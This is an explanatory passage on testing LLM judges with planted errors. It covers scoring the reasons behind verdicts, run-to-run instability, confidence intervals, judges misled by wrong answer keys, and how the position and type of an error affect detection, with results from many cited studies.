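They also checked each claim against search results, using 380 pairs that the rubric had scored as ties. The checker extracted the inserted error as a claim in 88.7% of cases and labeled it unsupported in 87.5% of those, or about 78% overall. It also found at least one unsupported claim in 55.3% of the original answers. The 78% and 55.3% cannot be combined into a balanced accuracy, because the first is measured per claim and the second per answer, and some of the apparent false alarms may have been real errors in the originals.

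### Right verdict, wrong reason

A judge could do well on yes-or-no verdicts through a habit that happens to work on the test items, such as distrusting short answers, but it might do worse on different items. Testers therefore need to score the judge's reason for each verdict separately from the verdict itself.

*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on long worked solutions in fields including medicine, mathematics and programming. The judge first classified each solution as correct or flawed. For flawed solutions, another model then compared the error the judge named with an expert's description. On graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o classified solutions about as well as Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini but was worse at naming the error, a difference that scoring only the verdicts would have missed.

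The hardest items were arguments that reached the right conclusion about a computer program through faulty reasoning. The best model identified the fault in 40% of them, compared with a human baseline of 26%. When experts disagree this much, some of the judge's apparent failures may be reasonable alternative descriptions of the fault.

Scores for locating errors have a similar practical limit. In an earlier, longer version, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) describe asking experts to leave one clear first error in each flawed science solution, so that its step number could serve as the answer. The 2026 version reports a test of these labels in which o3 received both the correct and flawed solutions. Its choice of first error matched the experts' only 78.5% of the time. The best judge, without the correct solution, identified the error in 69.1% of cases, so it was closer to the practical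 limit than that figure alone suggests.

Tang and colleagues combine everything in one strict score. A judge gets credit only if it picks the better conversation, names the turn with the flaw and chooses the right type from a list of seven:

credit = 1 if verdict, turn and type are all correct, and 0 otherwise

This makes lucky guesses rare. If each conversation had five turns, random answers would earn credit once in 70 attempts, versus once in two for the verdict alone. But a judge may understand a flaw and still give it the wrong label. Weaker judges overused one label, "evasion", by up to 41.6 percentage points. Dropping the type from the score barely changed the order of the 21 judges (a rank correlation of 0.968) but narrowed the gaps between them. Verdict and turn may therefore be enough for comparing judges, but the full score is a poor estimate of how many flaws a judge noticed.

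A short list of reasons works best when the test concerns one kind of error. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, tested whether judges notice that an answer cites a technical standard that a newer one has replaced. They counted a catch only if the judge named the cited document and gave "replaced" as the reason. They also made two counts of false alarms, one of mistaken claims about whether a document was in force and one of complaints of any kind. Using a strict rule for catches and a loose one for false alarms makes a judge look worse than it is.

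When the judge answers in its own words, the test needs a way to decide whether it found the planted error. *FLAWS* (2025), a benchmark of errors inserted into scientific papers, uses two methods. One counts how many words would have to change to turn the judge's excerpt into the excerpt that contains the planted error. The other has a model decide whether the two excerpts match. Under the second method, the judge succeeds if any one of its excerpts matches. Listing more passages gives it more chances, so the number of guesses needs a limit.

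Checking judges' reasons changes the score more in some tests than in others. Chen and colleagues found that 98.1% of their judges' catches named the requirement that the recommendation had broken, so the yes-or-no count was nearly right. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) looked only at correct verdicts on a set of difficult pairs, and found that Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a supporting reason for 83.3% of its correct verdicts and Gemini 2.5 Flash for 44.4%. The remaining verdicts lacked an adequate explanation, but that does not prove they were guesses.

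### Repeated runs

Because verdicts vary from run to run, some apparent catches are chance. In the clinical study, repeated verdicts agreed 93.4% of the time. Hassell, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues (2026), in *MAWILE*, a tool for auditing judges, separate this instability from the effect of an edit with three rates:

- The *repeat flip rate* is how often the verdict changes when the judge grades the same unaltered item again.
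- The *invariant flip rate* is how often a meaning-preserving edit changes the verdict by more than a permitted amount.
- The *degradation detection rate* is how often a harmful edit moves the verdict in the right direction.

Three judges were audited on MT-Bench (chatbot conversations scored from 1 to 10), Search Arena (pairs of answers based on web searches) and GSM8K (school mathematics marked right or wrong). The results below are percentages for edits written by the model Kimi K3. Accuracy is how often a judge agrees with the known answers on unaltered items.

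| Task | Judge | Accuracy | Degradations detected | Invariant flips | Repeat flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | GPT-5.6 Luna | 53.6 | 65.4 | 5.7 | 3.2 |
| | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 59.0 | 68.9 | 12.2 | 4.0 |
| | Gemma 3 4B | 49.6 | 53.0 | 2.4 | 0.1 |
| Search Arena | GPT-5.6 Luna | 58.0 | – | 10.5 | 5.2 |
| | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 66.1 | – | 8.1 | 2.6 |
| | Gemma 3 4B | 53.3 | – | 13.8 | 0.4 |
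| GSM8K | GPT-5.6 Luna | 96.0 | 54.9 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 98.0 | 67.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| | Gemma 3 4B | 90.8 | 9.2 | 3.6 | 0.4 |

Search Arena has no detection rates because damaging one of two answers doesn't always change which is better. If the damaged answer was already worse, it would still lose.

Gemma 3 4B, the smallest judge, was the most stable on MT-Bench but also the worst at detecting damage there, so some of its stability may be a failure to respond to the text. On Search Arena, it almost never changed its verdict on an unaltered pair, but harmless edits reversed 13.8% of its verdicts. Repeating a test on the same items would not have revealed this sensitivity to harmless edits.

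High accuracy did not guarantee detection either. On the mathematics problems, Gemma 3 4B was 90.8% accurate but detected only 9.2% of the harmful edits. If most of the unaltered answers were right, a judge that accepted nearly every answer would produce this pattern.

The detection rate also depended on which model wrote the edits. When Qwen 3.8 Max wrote them instead of Kimi K3, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's detection rate on the mathematics problems fell from 67.6% to 48.6%. Across all comparisons, switching the writer changed detection by 7.5 points on average and invariant flips by only 0.5.

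The harmful edits behind these rates include broken formatting and unmet requests as well as false statements. The scoring rules can also favour an unstable judge. In one MT-Bench audit, Hassell and colleagues ignored a one-point change after a harmless edit but counted any fall in score after a harmful one. A judge whose scores shifted by a point at random would therefore not be penalised on the harmless edits, and would be credited with detecting some of the harmful ones.

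### Sampling error

Even a perfectly repeatable judge would get a different detection rate on a different set of items. The Wilson interval is a standard way to express this uncertainty. For an observed share *p* out of *n* items, its 95% limits are

[*p* + *k*²/2*n* ± *k* √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *k*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *k*²/*n*), with *k* = 1.96.

Judge A caught 90 of 100 planted errors, which gives a confidence interval of about 0.83 to 0.94 for its detection rate. If another judge caught 86 on a similar test, the difference could easily be due to chance.

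Having too few clean controls causes more trouble. Judge B raised 5 false alarms on 100 clean controls, so the interval for its false-alarm rate runs from about 2% to 11%. If 5% of real answers are wrong and B's detection rate is held at 70%, the share of its flags that are right could be from about 25% to 63%. A tester who wants to know how often B's flags are right should add clean controls before adding corrupted answers.

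The formula assumes the items are independent, which is often untrue. Five corrupted copies of one reference answer share a topic and a source, so a judge that misreads the source may miss all five. The clinical study allows for this by resampling whole tasks, with every record from a task kept together. Chen and colleagues do something similar, since their 4,551 judgments came from only 19 tasks. Running each judge three times on every version of a task helped measure the judge's consistency but added no new errors to find.

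## When the answer key itself is wrong

When the planted error is in the answer key, what counts as success depends on the judge's instructions. A judge told to grade against the key should follow it, while one asked to find the truth should point out the error.

There are good reasons to want a judge to follow the answer key, and also to want it to question the key. Facts change after a model's training ends, so a judge that trusts its memory over an up-to-date key will reject current answers. But keys also contain mistakes. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) checked the 40 keys that GPT-4 had written for the mathematics and reasoning questions in MT-Bench and found that 15 had a wrong answer or invalid reasoning. A judge that follows such a key applies the key's mistakes to every model it grades.

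### One question in four pairings

Lee and colleagues ran their test, which pairs a true or false key with a true or false answer, on 13 judges. They took about 3,450 questions from four public collections, including NQ-Open (general knowledge) and SciQ (science). The question about Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*, with Bing Russell as the false key, gives these four pairings:

| Key | Answer to grade | Verdict the key requires | How often GPT-4o gave that verdict |
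|---|---|---|---|
| Shere Khan | Shere Khan | Correct | 94.5% |
| Shere Khan | Bing Russell | Incorrect | 98.5% |
| Bing Russell | Shere Khan | Incorrect | 91.7% |
| Bing Russell | Bing Russell | Correct | 26.8% |

The percentages cover all NQ-Open questions with randomly chosen false keys. When the key and the answer were both false, GPT-4o only had to check that two names matched, but it gave the wrong verdict almost three times out of four.

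The judge's reasoning on the Mowgli question shows why. The judge noted that the answer matched the name in the key, but marked it wrong because it considered Shere Khan the right answer. A test of error detection would credit the judge with finding the error and giving the right reason, but this test counts the result as a failure.

### Similar scores, different behaviour

With random false keys, accuracy on SciQ fell from 98.5% to 49.8% for GPT-4o and from 98.6% to 49.3% for Qwen-3-30B, an open-weight model. Lee and colleagues describe substantial drops in all their judges, but GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 percentage points on any of the four collections.

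These accuracies average two pairings, which hides large differences in what the judges did. The next table separates the pairings for SciQ with random false keys. A judge that always followed the key would score 100% in both columns.

| Judge | Rejected the true answer | Accepted the false answer that matched the key | Rule that fits best |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.8% | 98.8% | Follow the key |
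| GPT-4o | 85.5% | 14.0% | Accept only what is true and also matches the key |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 42.1% | 30.3% | Go by what is true |
| Qwen-3-4B, reasoning version | 24.0% | 92.7% | Accept whatever is true or matches the key |

GPT-4o and the small Qwen model have fairly similar averages, 49.8% and 58.3%, but they make opposite mistakes. When the key is false, GPT-4o rejects nearly everything, while the Qwen model accepts nearly everything. Only Llama-3.3-70B comes close to judging by its own knowledge instead of the key.

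The grading instructions may partly excuse GPT-4o's verdicts. Lee and colleagues used a popular grading prompt from OpenAI's SimpleQA test, which defines correctness by comparison with a "gold target". But the prompt's rule on hedged answers also requires a correct response to contain "no incorrect information". A judge could reasonably read that as a reason to reject a false answer, even one that matches a false key.

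### Why judges depart from the key

Lee and colleagues blame the judges' stored knowledge, and most of their evidence supports this. Judges departed from the key more often when it was absurd than when it was plausible. For a question about who won the award for best goalkeeper at the 2006 football World Cup, the true key was Gianluigi Buffon. The random false key was Joyce John II, who is not a footballer, and the plausible false key was Jens Lehmann, another goalkeeper. On NQ-Open, GPT-4o accepted 26.8% of the answers that matched a random false key and 71.2% of those that matched a plausible one. For Llama-3.3-70B, the figures were 54.3% and 98.4%.

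On questions about people, the researchers replaced the right name with one of the 50 most viewed or 50 least viewed people in PopQA, ranked by visits to their Wikipedia pages. Famous names caused larger drops in accuracy. A model has enough information about Dwayne Johnson to make it unlikely that he played the Elephant Man, but it may have none that rules out an obscure name. Judges also followed a false key more often when the question was about something that changes quickly, where their own information was probably less reliable.

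Another test is harder to interpret. Lee and colleagues took questions on which a judge's own answer differed from the original key, and used the judge's answer as the new key. The difference in accuracy between the two keys almost vanished. They conclude that judges can follow a key that doesn't contradict what they believe. But on these questions the original key contradicted the judge's belief, so a judge that always favored its beliefs over the key should have done worse with the original. The judges may have held these beliefs only weakly. Some of their answers were also close to the original, such as "secularism" for "separationism".

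### Prompts that try to enforce the key

Lee and colleagues tried four changes to the prompt with GPT-4o. The table shows how many percentage points GPT-4o's accuracy fell when random false keys replaced the true ones.

| Prompt | NQ-Open | SciQ | PopQA | FreshQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 37.3 | 48.7 | 27.1 | 32.8 |
| Told to use only the key | 22.5 | 34.1 | 18.5 | 21.5 |
| Given examples with false keys | 33.3 | 49.2 | 25.9 | 28.4 |
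| Told to reason first | 40.3 | 66.2 | 15.7 | 35.0 |
| Majority vote over several reasoned grades | 42.7 | 65.4 | 16.7 | 39.6 |

Explicitly telling the judges to ignore outside knowledge helped on every collection, so unclear instructions probably caused some of the original failure. But more than half of the loss remained, and unclear instructions can't easily explain that part.

Having the judge reason before grading increased the loss on three of the four collections. The researchers read 50 cases that GPT-4o had graded correctly under the standard prompt but incorrectly after reasoning, and in all 50 it had used its own knowledge to dispute the key. With plausible false keys, reasoning reduced the loss on all four collections. The effect may differ because reasoning gives the model more opportunity both to notice that a key is absurd and to compare the answer with the key carefully.

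### Convincing keys on hard questions

Krumdick and colleagues scored judges by their agreement with human experts on whether an answer was right, so a judge that followed a false key scored lower. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions with worked solutions, and the researchers added the 40 MT-Bench questions with corrected keys. Six models answered all 200 questions, and three people graded each answer. Five of the six models then acted as judges.

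People made the false keys by editing worked solutions to reach a wrong result while keeping the original style. One real question asks for nine months' expense on a two-year lease costing $21,000 in total. The expense is $10,500 a year, so the correct key gives $7,875. An editor could make the key false by charging a full year, and a judge that graded by that key would mark $7,875 wrong.

The table gives agreement with the experts as Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It covers the questions that GPT-4o could answer, and the last two columns split the cases by whether the judge itself could answer the question.

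| Key shown to the judge | All cases | Judge could answer | Judge could not answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by a person | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.57 |
| Written by GPT-4o, confirmed correct | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.52 |
| None | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.22 |
| Edited to be wrong | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.24 |

Judges did much worse with a false key than with no key. A key taken from an unrelated question gave 0.50, about the same as no key, so the harm came from the convincing error and not simply from useless text in the prompt. Being able to answer the question did not visibly protect judges from a false key. Kappa depends partly on how many of the answers are right, so the last two columns are only roughly comparable.

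This result seems to conflict with Lee and colleagues' finding that judges resist false keys, but the two studies used very different keys. A detailed solution with one wrong step is more persuasive than a random name and takes more work to check. Even in Lee and colleagues' study, judges mostly followed plausible keys. The studies also score judges differently, so a judge that followed every false key would get a perfect score from Lee and colleagues and a poor one from Krumdick and colleagues.

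In the first version of their paper, Krumdick and colleagues looked at answers that judges had accepted despite a false key. Most of these verdicts were mistakes, but in some cases the judge had identified the error in the key and overruled it. Counting acceptances alone would not have distinguished these cases from the mistakes.

### Keys that judges write themselves

A judge without a key can answer the question first and use its own answer as the key. If that answer is wrong, the key contains an error that nobody planted and that the judge is poorly placed to notice. Krumdick and colleagues had GPT-4o write its own key and then use it to choose the correct answer from a pair. Its kappa was 0.86 on questions it could answer and 0.16 on questions it couldn't.

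Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do Before You Judge*, studied the same method with 11 judges. They wanted to know whether a model that answers a question correctly also grades other models' answers to it correctly. A simple correlation would mislead, because the judges tended to accept answers. On average, depending on the judge, the share they accepted was 11 to 22 percentage points higher than the share that was right. They therefore did well on right answers whatever they knew. To remove this effect, the researchers used a partial correlation:

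*r*(*G*, *J* | *A*) = [*r*(*G*, *J*) − *r*(*G*, *A*) *r*(*J*, *A*)] / √[(1 − *r*(*G*, *A*)²)(1 − *r*(*J*, *A*)²)]

*G* is 1 if the judge answers the question correctly, *J* is 1 if its verdict is correct, and *A* is 1 if the answer it grades is correct. Otherwise each is 0. The function *r* is the ordinary correlation between two of them.

The partial correlation was below 0.3 in 25 of 33 judge-dataset combinations when judges reasoned without a key. When they used their own answers as keys, it rose by about 0.35 on average and exceeded 0.5 in 22 of the 33.

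A higher correlation doesn't necessarily mean better grading, because the correlation also rises if a judge grades worse on the questions it gets wrong. This is likely when the judge grades against its own wrong answer. On MMLU Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, the method improved grading only for judges that answered more than about half of the questions correctly. Lin and colleagues warn that a judge may mark a correct answer wrong because it differs from the judge's own incorrect one. They recommend the method only for models that are good at the subject.

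### Grading with and without a key

Removing the key avoids these problems but makes judges more lenient. In *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, Chalamalasetti and Vajjala (2026) tested judges in three languages and found that the judges tended to accept wrong answers without a key. Adding a key reversed up to 85% of verdicts in some settings. These changes generally brought the judges closer to the human verdicts on a sample that people had also graded.

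*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence (2026)* reports a similar effect in exam grading. When judges had the marking scheme, the choice of judge accounted for only 0.2% of the variation in scores. Removing the scheme raised scores and made judges disagree more. The official answer was by far the most important part of the scheme. If that answer is wrong, several judges may agree on the same wrong grade, so their agreement is not evidence that the key is correct.

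Averaging several judges also doesn't help when the answer key omits some correct answers. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* points out that the judges all give the omitted answers low scores.

According to *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, the value of a key depends on how many answers are acceptable. On 500 pairs of answers, judges reached a balanced accuracy of 0.919 with a key, 0.852 with only the source material, and 0.645 with neither. The key's advantage was partly mechanical because the correct answers in this test repeated the key. On summaries, where many different texts are acceptable, a key led the judge to flag more of the correct sentences, but the increase was small enough that its statistical significance depended on the scoring method.

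### What silence about a wrong key can mean

Suppose a judge is given the footbridge passage and a key that lists the reopening date as May 2021 instead of May 2020. It marks the correct answer wrong and doesn't mention the error in the key. It may have noticed the error but followed the key because its task was to grade against it. Or it may have missed the error, either because it couldn't work out the right date or because it could have but didn't check.

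To separate these explanations, the tester can give the same judge the same passage, question and key in a new conversation and ask whether the key is correct. If the judge still can't find the error, ignorance is the most likely explanation. If it can, the tester still needs to know whether the judge noticed the error while grading. To find out, the tester can add an optional space for comments on the key to the grading prompt, while still telling the judge to grade by the key as written.

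| Asked directly about the key | Optional comment while grading | Most likely reason for the original silence |
|---|---|---|
| Finds the error | Reports the error | Obedience |
| Finds the error | Says nothing | Inattention |
| Misses the error | Says nothing | Ignorance |

The comment space is an imperfect test, because its presence may prompt a judge to check a key it would otherwise have trusted. A judge may also notice an error and leave the space blank. The guidelines in *Judging the Judges* (2024) gave human graders an option similar to the comment space, letting them mark an answer "maybe correct" or "maybe incorrect" if they felt they lacked the knowledge to judge it.

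Lee and colleagues' experiment contains part of this test. Before using a plausible false key, they asked all 13 judges whether it was the right answer, and kept it only if none said yes. GPT-5 had therefore rejected all of these keys. When it graded NQ-Open answers against them, it still accepted 99.6% of the false answers that matched them and rejected 97.0% of the true ones. Ignorance probably doesn't explain these grades. But the prompt allowed only a one-letter reply, so GPT-5 couldn't object, and its grades can't show whether it noticed the conflict.

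Both added conditions also need correct keys as controls, to reveal a judge that questions every key.

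## How the place and kind of an error affect detection

The place of an error can mean its position in the answer, its distance from the text that contradicts it, or the amount of other text around the two. Suppose the source says that two of the footbridge's cables had rusted, and a long answer says four. A tester can change the error's position by putting that sentence first or last in the answer. The tester can change the distance, without changing the answer, by moving the source's sentence about the cables to an earlier page. Adding ten pages about other bridges in front of the source changes only the total length. Experiments on position often change more than one of these at once, which accounts for some of their disagreement.

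### Early or late in the answer

*C2-Faith* (Mittal and Arike, 2026) planted errors in 450 worked solutions to competition mathematics problems, whose steps people had already marked as correct. A model rewrote one step in each solution, between 30% and 90% of the way through, so that it no longer followed from the steps before it. Each judge saw the solution only up to and including the altered step, then reported whether that step followed. The judges also graded the original steps, which gave a false-alarm rate.

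| Judge | Errors detected | False alarms | Balanced accuracy | Detection late in the solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82.7% | 11.4% | 0.86 | Higher |
| o4-mini | 92.0% | 10.4% | 0.91 | Higher |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 94.7% | 29.6% | 0.83 | Nearly flat |

GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, two OpenAI models from 2025, detected late errors more often than early ones. The errors o4-mini caught were on average 56% of the way through the solution, compared with 49% for those it missed. DeepSeek-V3.1 caught almost every error, so its detection rate could not be much higher for late errors.

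In this experiment the altered step was always the last thing the judge read, so a late error came with more working to check it against, but the judge never had to find it in a complete solution. The judges may have rejected late steps more readily whether or not they were wrong, and the false-alarm rates can't rule this out because they combine all positions. Late steps may also contain more mathematical symbols. The altered steps that o4-mini caught had a much higher density of symbols than the ones it missed, so what looks like an effect of position could be an effect of the kind of step.

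Mittal and Arike also gave the judges complete solutions and asked for the first faulty step. The judges flagged 88% to 94% of the altered solutions, but also 40% to 55% of the unaltered ones. They named the right step in only 56% to 68% of the altered solutions, and their guesses were on average 0.4 to 1.2 steps too early. Mittal and Arike suggest that judges stop at the first step that looks suspicious. With so many false alarms, some of those early guesses were probably objections to sound steps. A late error comes after more sound steps, so it could be harder to locate in a complete solution even if it is easier to recognise when shown alone.

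A very different test seems to show that errors are easier to detect when they come early. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) had a model answer general-knowledge questions and show its reasoning. They then added four sentences on unrelated subjects, such as the length of the Earth's orbit and the number of bones in an adult skeleton, either before or after the reasoning. All four sentences were true in one version, and three were false in another, including one that gave the Earth's orbit as 100 days. The judge saw the question, the reasoning and the answer, and replied "certain" if it was sure the answer was correct and "uncertain" otherwise. The table shows the pass rate, the percentage of answers the judge called certain.

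| Judge | No added sentences | True, placed first | True, placed last | False, placed first | False, placed last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 91.0 | 61.0 | 86.0 | 47.6 | 76.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 87.4 | 58.0 | 81.6 | 53.2 | 67.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 85.0 | 74.8 | 88.8 | 71.6 | 81.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97.2 | 92.8 | 95.4 | 95.2 | 95.6 |
| GPT-4o | 48.6 | 18.4 | 39.2 | 23.4 | 36.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 24.4 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 0.0 | 10.0 |

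For all six judges, the pass rate was lower when the inserted sentences came first than when they came last, whether the sentences were true or false, so most of this effect can't come from noticing a falsehood. Comparing false sentences with true ones in the same place is a better measure of whether judges notice errors. Making the sentences false lowered Qwen3-8B's pass rate by 13.4 points at the start and 9.8 at the end, and Qwen3-14B's by 4.8 points at the start and 13.8 at the end. GPT-4o's pass rate was higher with false sentences at the start than with true ones there. The experiment therefore shows that an interruption lowers the pass rate more at the start, but not that judges notice errors better there.

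A lower pass rate did not mean better grading either. In this experiment, 44.8% of the answers were right. With true sentences placed first, GPT-4o was certain of only 18.4% of all answers, so it withheld approval from at least 59% of the right ones. The added sentences were unrelated to the questions, and a judge that graded only the answer would have ignored them.

The two position results can both hold for the same judge, because a judge could be better at spotting late errors and still treat early ones as more serious. Mittal and Arike asked judges about a single step, and a judge has more earlier reasoning to check a later step against. Tu and colleagues asked about the final answer, and they suggest that judges, like people, discount a whole argument if it begins badly. Unrelated facts may also look most out of place at the start, because reasoning usually begins by restating the question.

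### Distance and length

In a long text, a judge may have to connect an error with a sentence many pages earlier. Wan and Chen (2026), in *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking*, used a judge to count contradictions in model-written stories of up to 100,000 words. When a judge read whole stories, it reported about 3.7 contradictions per story at 20,000 words and 9.3 at 100,000, only 2.5 times as many in five times the text. The longer stories may have had fewer contradictions per page, but Wan and Chen thought the judge was failing to list them all. They therefore asked it to report only contradictions that surfaced in roughly the last 10,000 words, using everything earlier as evidence.

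This made the list shorter, but the judge still had to find facts from far back in the story. To test whether it could, Wan and Chen inserted pairs of sentences that contradicted each other. The later sentence was in the final part of the story. The earlier one was just before that part, halfway through the preceding text, or in the opening chapter. Both sentences contained a unique marker, so a program could search the judge's report for it. Wan and Chen used 120 contradictory pairs, spread over four story lengths, and 24 controls in which the two sentences agreed.

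The judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, reported all 120 contradictions, 119 of them under the intended error category. It caught them even when the contradictory sentences were about 101,000 words apart, and neither distance nor story length made a measurable difference. But it also flagged 79% of the clean controls for something, most often a shift in style that the inserted text had caused. If any report counts as a detection, the balanced accuracy is only about 0.60.

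A stricter count includes only reports of the exact type of contradiction the testers planted. By that count, the judge caught 117 of the 120 and raised false alarms on six of the 24 controls, for a balanced accuracy of 0.86. With so few controls, the 95% interval for the false-alarm rate runs from about 12% to 45%.

The test is good evidence that distance alone did not stop this judge from finding a contradiction. It is weaker evidence about ordinary contradictions, because the planted sentences were explicit and their shared marker made them easy to connect. If a character who cannot swim in the first chapter crosses a lake alone in the thirtieth, the two passages may share no unusual word. The result also depended on the judge. In an earlier trial with a weaker judge, detection fell from 93% in stories of 10,000 to 20,000 words to 53% in stories of 50,000 to 100,000.

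In 2025, leading models had trouble with much shorter documents. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) introduced SPOT, a collection of 91 natural errors from 83 scientific papers. The papers' authors had acknowledged every error. The papers averaged about 13,000 tokens, and the best model, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1% of the errors. To test the effect of length, the researchers gave the models only the page containing the error for 36 of the errors.

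| Model | Change in detection rate, page instead of paper |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +13.5 points |
| o3 | +8.5 points |
| Llama 4 Maverick | +2.2 points |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | +2.1 points |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | −0.1 points |

With shorter text, the most improved model found about five more of the 36 errors. Those errors did not include faulty proofs, which often depend on definitions elsewhere in the paper, or errors that spanned several sections. Son and colleagues therefore tested whether models do better with less text to search, but not whether they can connect distant passages. Shorter text clearly helped two of the models, though these results are now mainly of historical interest. A 2026 test on long stories had a much better result, but it used a newer model and more conspicuous errors, so comparing the two tests can't show how much judges have improved.

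### Numbers, negations and names

Some kinds of error may be easier to catch than others, wherever they appear. Mittal and Arike grouped their altered steps by how much of the wording had changed and reported how often o4-mini caught the steps in each group.

| Edit | Number of steps | Caught by o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Number swap | 130 | 93.1% |
| Operator swap, such as "add" to "subtract" | 117 | 94.9% |
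| Minor rewrite | 161 | 91.3% |
| Moderate rewrite | 37 | 81.1% |
| Major rewrite | 5 | 100% |

Moderate rewrites were the hardest to detect. They changed enough words to be difficult to compare directly with the earlier steps, but still read like plausible mathematics. But there were only 37 of them, and the 95% interval for their detection rate runs from about 66% to 91%. o4-mini also tended to miss altered steps that used procedural words such as "let", "cancel" and "substitute". It did better on steps with fractions, square roots and other things it could calculate.

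One of the number swaps changed "5! = 120" to "4! = 24". The exclamation mark means the product of the whole numbers from 1 to the number shown, so both equations are true. The altered step is wrong only because the problem calls for five, so a judge that checked the arithmetic without reading the earlier steps would accept it.

o4-mini detected number swaps at a high rate, whereas the judges tested by Taşaltı and colleagues accepted solutions with one altered number about as often as the originals. But o4-mini had to check only one step, which the tester had chosen, while those judges graded complete solutions that still ended in the right answer. A detection rate for "number errors" therefore means little without a description of what the judge had to check.

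*ReFACT* (Wang, Preiß and colleagues, 2025) compared negations with replaced terms in 1,001 answers to science questions from Reddit. A model either reversed a claim or replaced a term, for example changing "your DNA" to "your RNA". People then checked the altered answers and kept only those that were false but plausible. In the final batch, they kept fewer than 60%. Nine models had to mark the wrong words.

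| Judge | Negations located | Replaced terms located |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 66% | 47% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 69% | 13% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 61% | 46% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 59% | 7% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 44% | 46% |

The first four judges located negations much more often. For Gemma-3-12B and the four smaller models not shown, the two rates differed by at most eight points in either direction.

Part of the gap comes from the scoring. For a negation, the judge had to mark the whole sentence, but for a replaced term it had to mark only the term. An answer counted as correct if

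characters in both passages / characters in either passage ≥ 0.5

If the wrong term is "your RNA" and the judge marks "your RNA is copied", the passages share eight of 18 characters, an overlap of 0.44. This is below the threshold, so the judge fails even though it has found the error. GPT-4o-mini located only 7% of the replaced terms by this rule, but its average overlap was 0.20, so at least about a quarter of its answers must have overlapped the wrong term without meeting the threshold.

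Long quotations can't explain all the failures, though. Wang and colleagues classified 61% of 5,826 wrong locations from all the models as unrelated to the real error. Judges often marked a prominent technical term elsewhere in the answer.

In a further test, the wrong term was marked and the model had to restore the original. GPT-4o did so exactly in 28% of cases. In preliminary trials, models could almost always reverse a negation. This suggests that replaced terms are harder to correct even when the error is marked, but the repairs are very different, because undoing a negation may only require removing "not", while restoring a term requires finding the right one among many.

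### Missing statements

An omission adds no false statement to an answer, so the judge has to work out what is missing. Mittal and Arike tested this by removing 10% to 70% of the middle steps from their correct solutions. Judges rated the completeness of the remaining reasoning from 0 to 4. For comparison, GPT-4.1 was given the full solution and a list of the removed steps, and it produced reference ratings.

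| Middle steps removed | Reference rating | GPT-4.1 | o4-mini | DeepSeek-V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.47 | 3.82 | 3.75 | 3.90 |
| 30% | 3.06 | 3.74 | 3.63 | 3.86 |
| 50% | 2.44 | 3.39 | 3.26 | 3.67 |
| 70% | 2.17 | 2.95 | 2.91 | 3.29 |

The judges lowered their ratings when steps were missing, but not by enough. From the smallest cut to the largest, the reference rating fell by 1.30 points and the judges' ratings by 0.61 to 0.87. Even with 70% of the middle steps gone, more than half of each judge's ratings were 3 or 4. The size of the gap is uncertain because a model, not a person, supplied the reference ratings. A list of removed steps may also make a rater stricter about gaps that a reader could easily fill.

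A judge with a complete reference can look for omissions by comparing the report with it, but may still miscount them. In *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation across Modalities*, Bologna, Wilkens and colleagues (2026) studied judges that compare a report on a medical scan with a reference report. They had GPT-4.1 plant one, two or three errors of the same kind in a correct report without changing anything else. The errors were either false findings, such as a fracture that the scan does not show, or missing findings. GPT-4.1 then checked each altered report for plausibility, and an expert who read 100 of them found six implausible. Bologna and colleagues conclude that the judges' scores follow radiologists' ratings overall, but the judges tend to miscount errors such as omissions.

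A judge might miscount errors because it overlooked a missing finding, reported it twice, or put it in the wrong category. Planting a known number of errors of one kind helps to distinguish these possibilities, because the tester knows the correct count.

### Moving one error through several places

When a tester plants errors at random places, the early errors and the late ones concern different statements. To separate place from kind, the tester can move the same error through several places. This works best when the answer consists of statements that make sense in any order. For the footbridge, four such statements are:

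- **Opening:** The bridge opened in 1962.
- **Rust:** An inspector found rust in two of the six cables.
- **Closure:** The council closed the bridge in March 2019.
- **Reopening:** The bridge reopened in May 2020.

The tester writes the answer in four orders, so that each statement appears once in each place.

| First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rust | Closure | Reopening | Opening |
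| Opening | Rust | Closure | Reopening |
| Reopening | Opening | Rust | Closure |
| Closure | Reopening | Opening | Rust |

Only the statement about rust is false. The judge grades each order twice, in separate conversations, once with the false statement and once with the true one. This gives a detection rate and a false-alarm rate for each place, and the tester can compare the difference between the two rates across places. The statement's importance to the text, which researchers have also varied in studies of human readers, stays the same.

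The same statement can also carry different kinds of error:

| Kind of error | Altered statement |
|---|---|
| Number swap | An inspector found rust in four of the six cables. |
| Negation | An inspector found no rust in the six cables. |
| Replaced term | A cyclist found rust in two of the six cables. |

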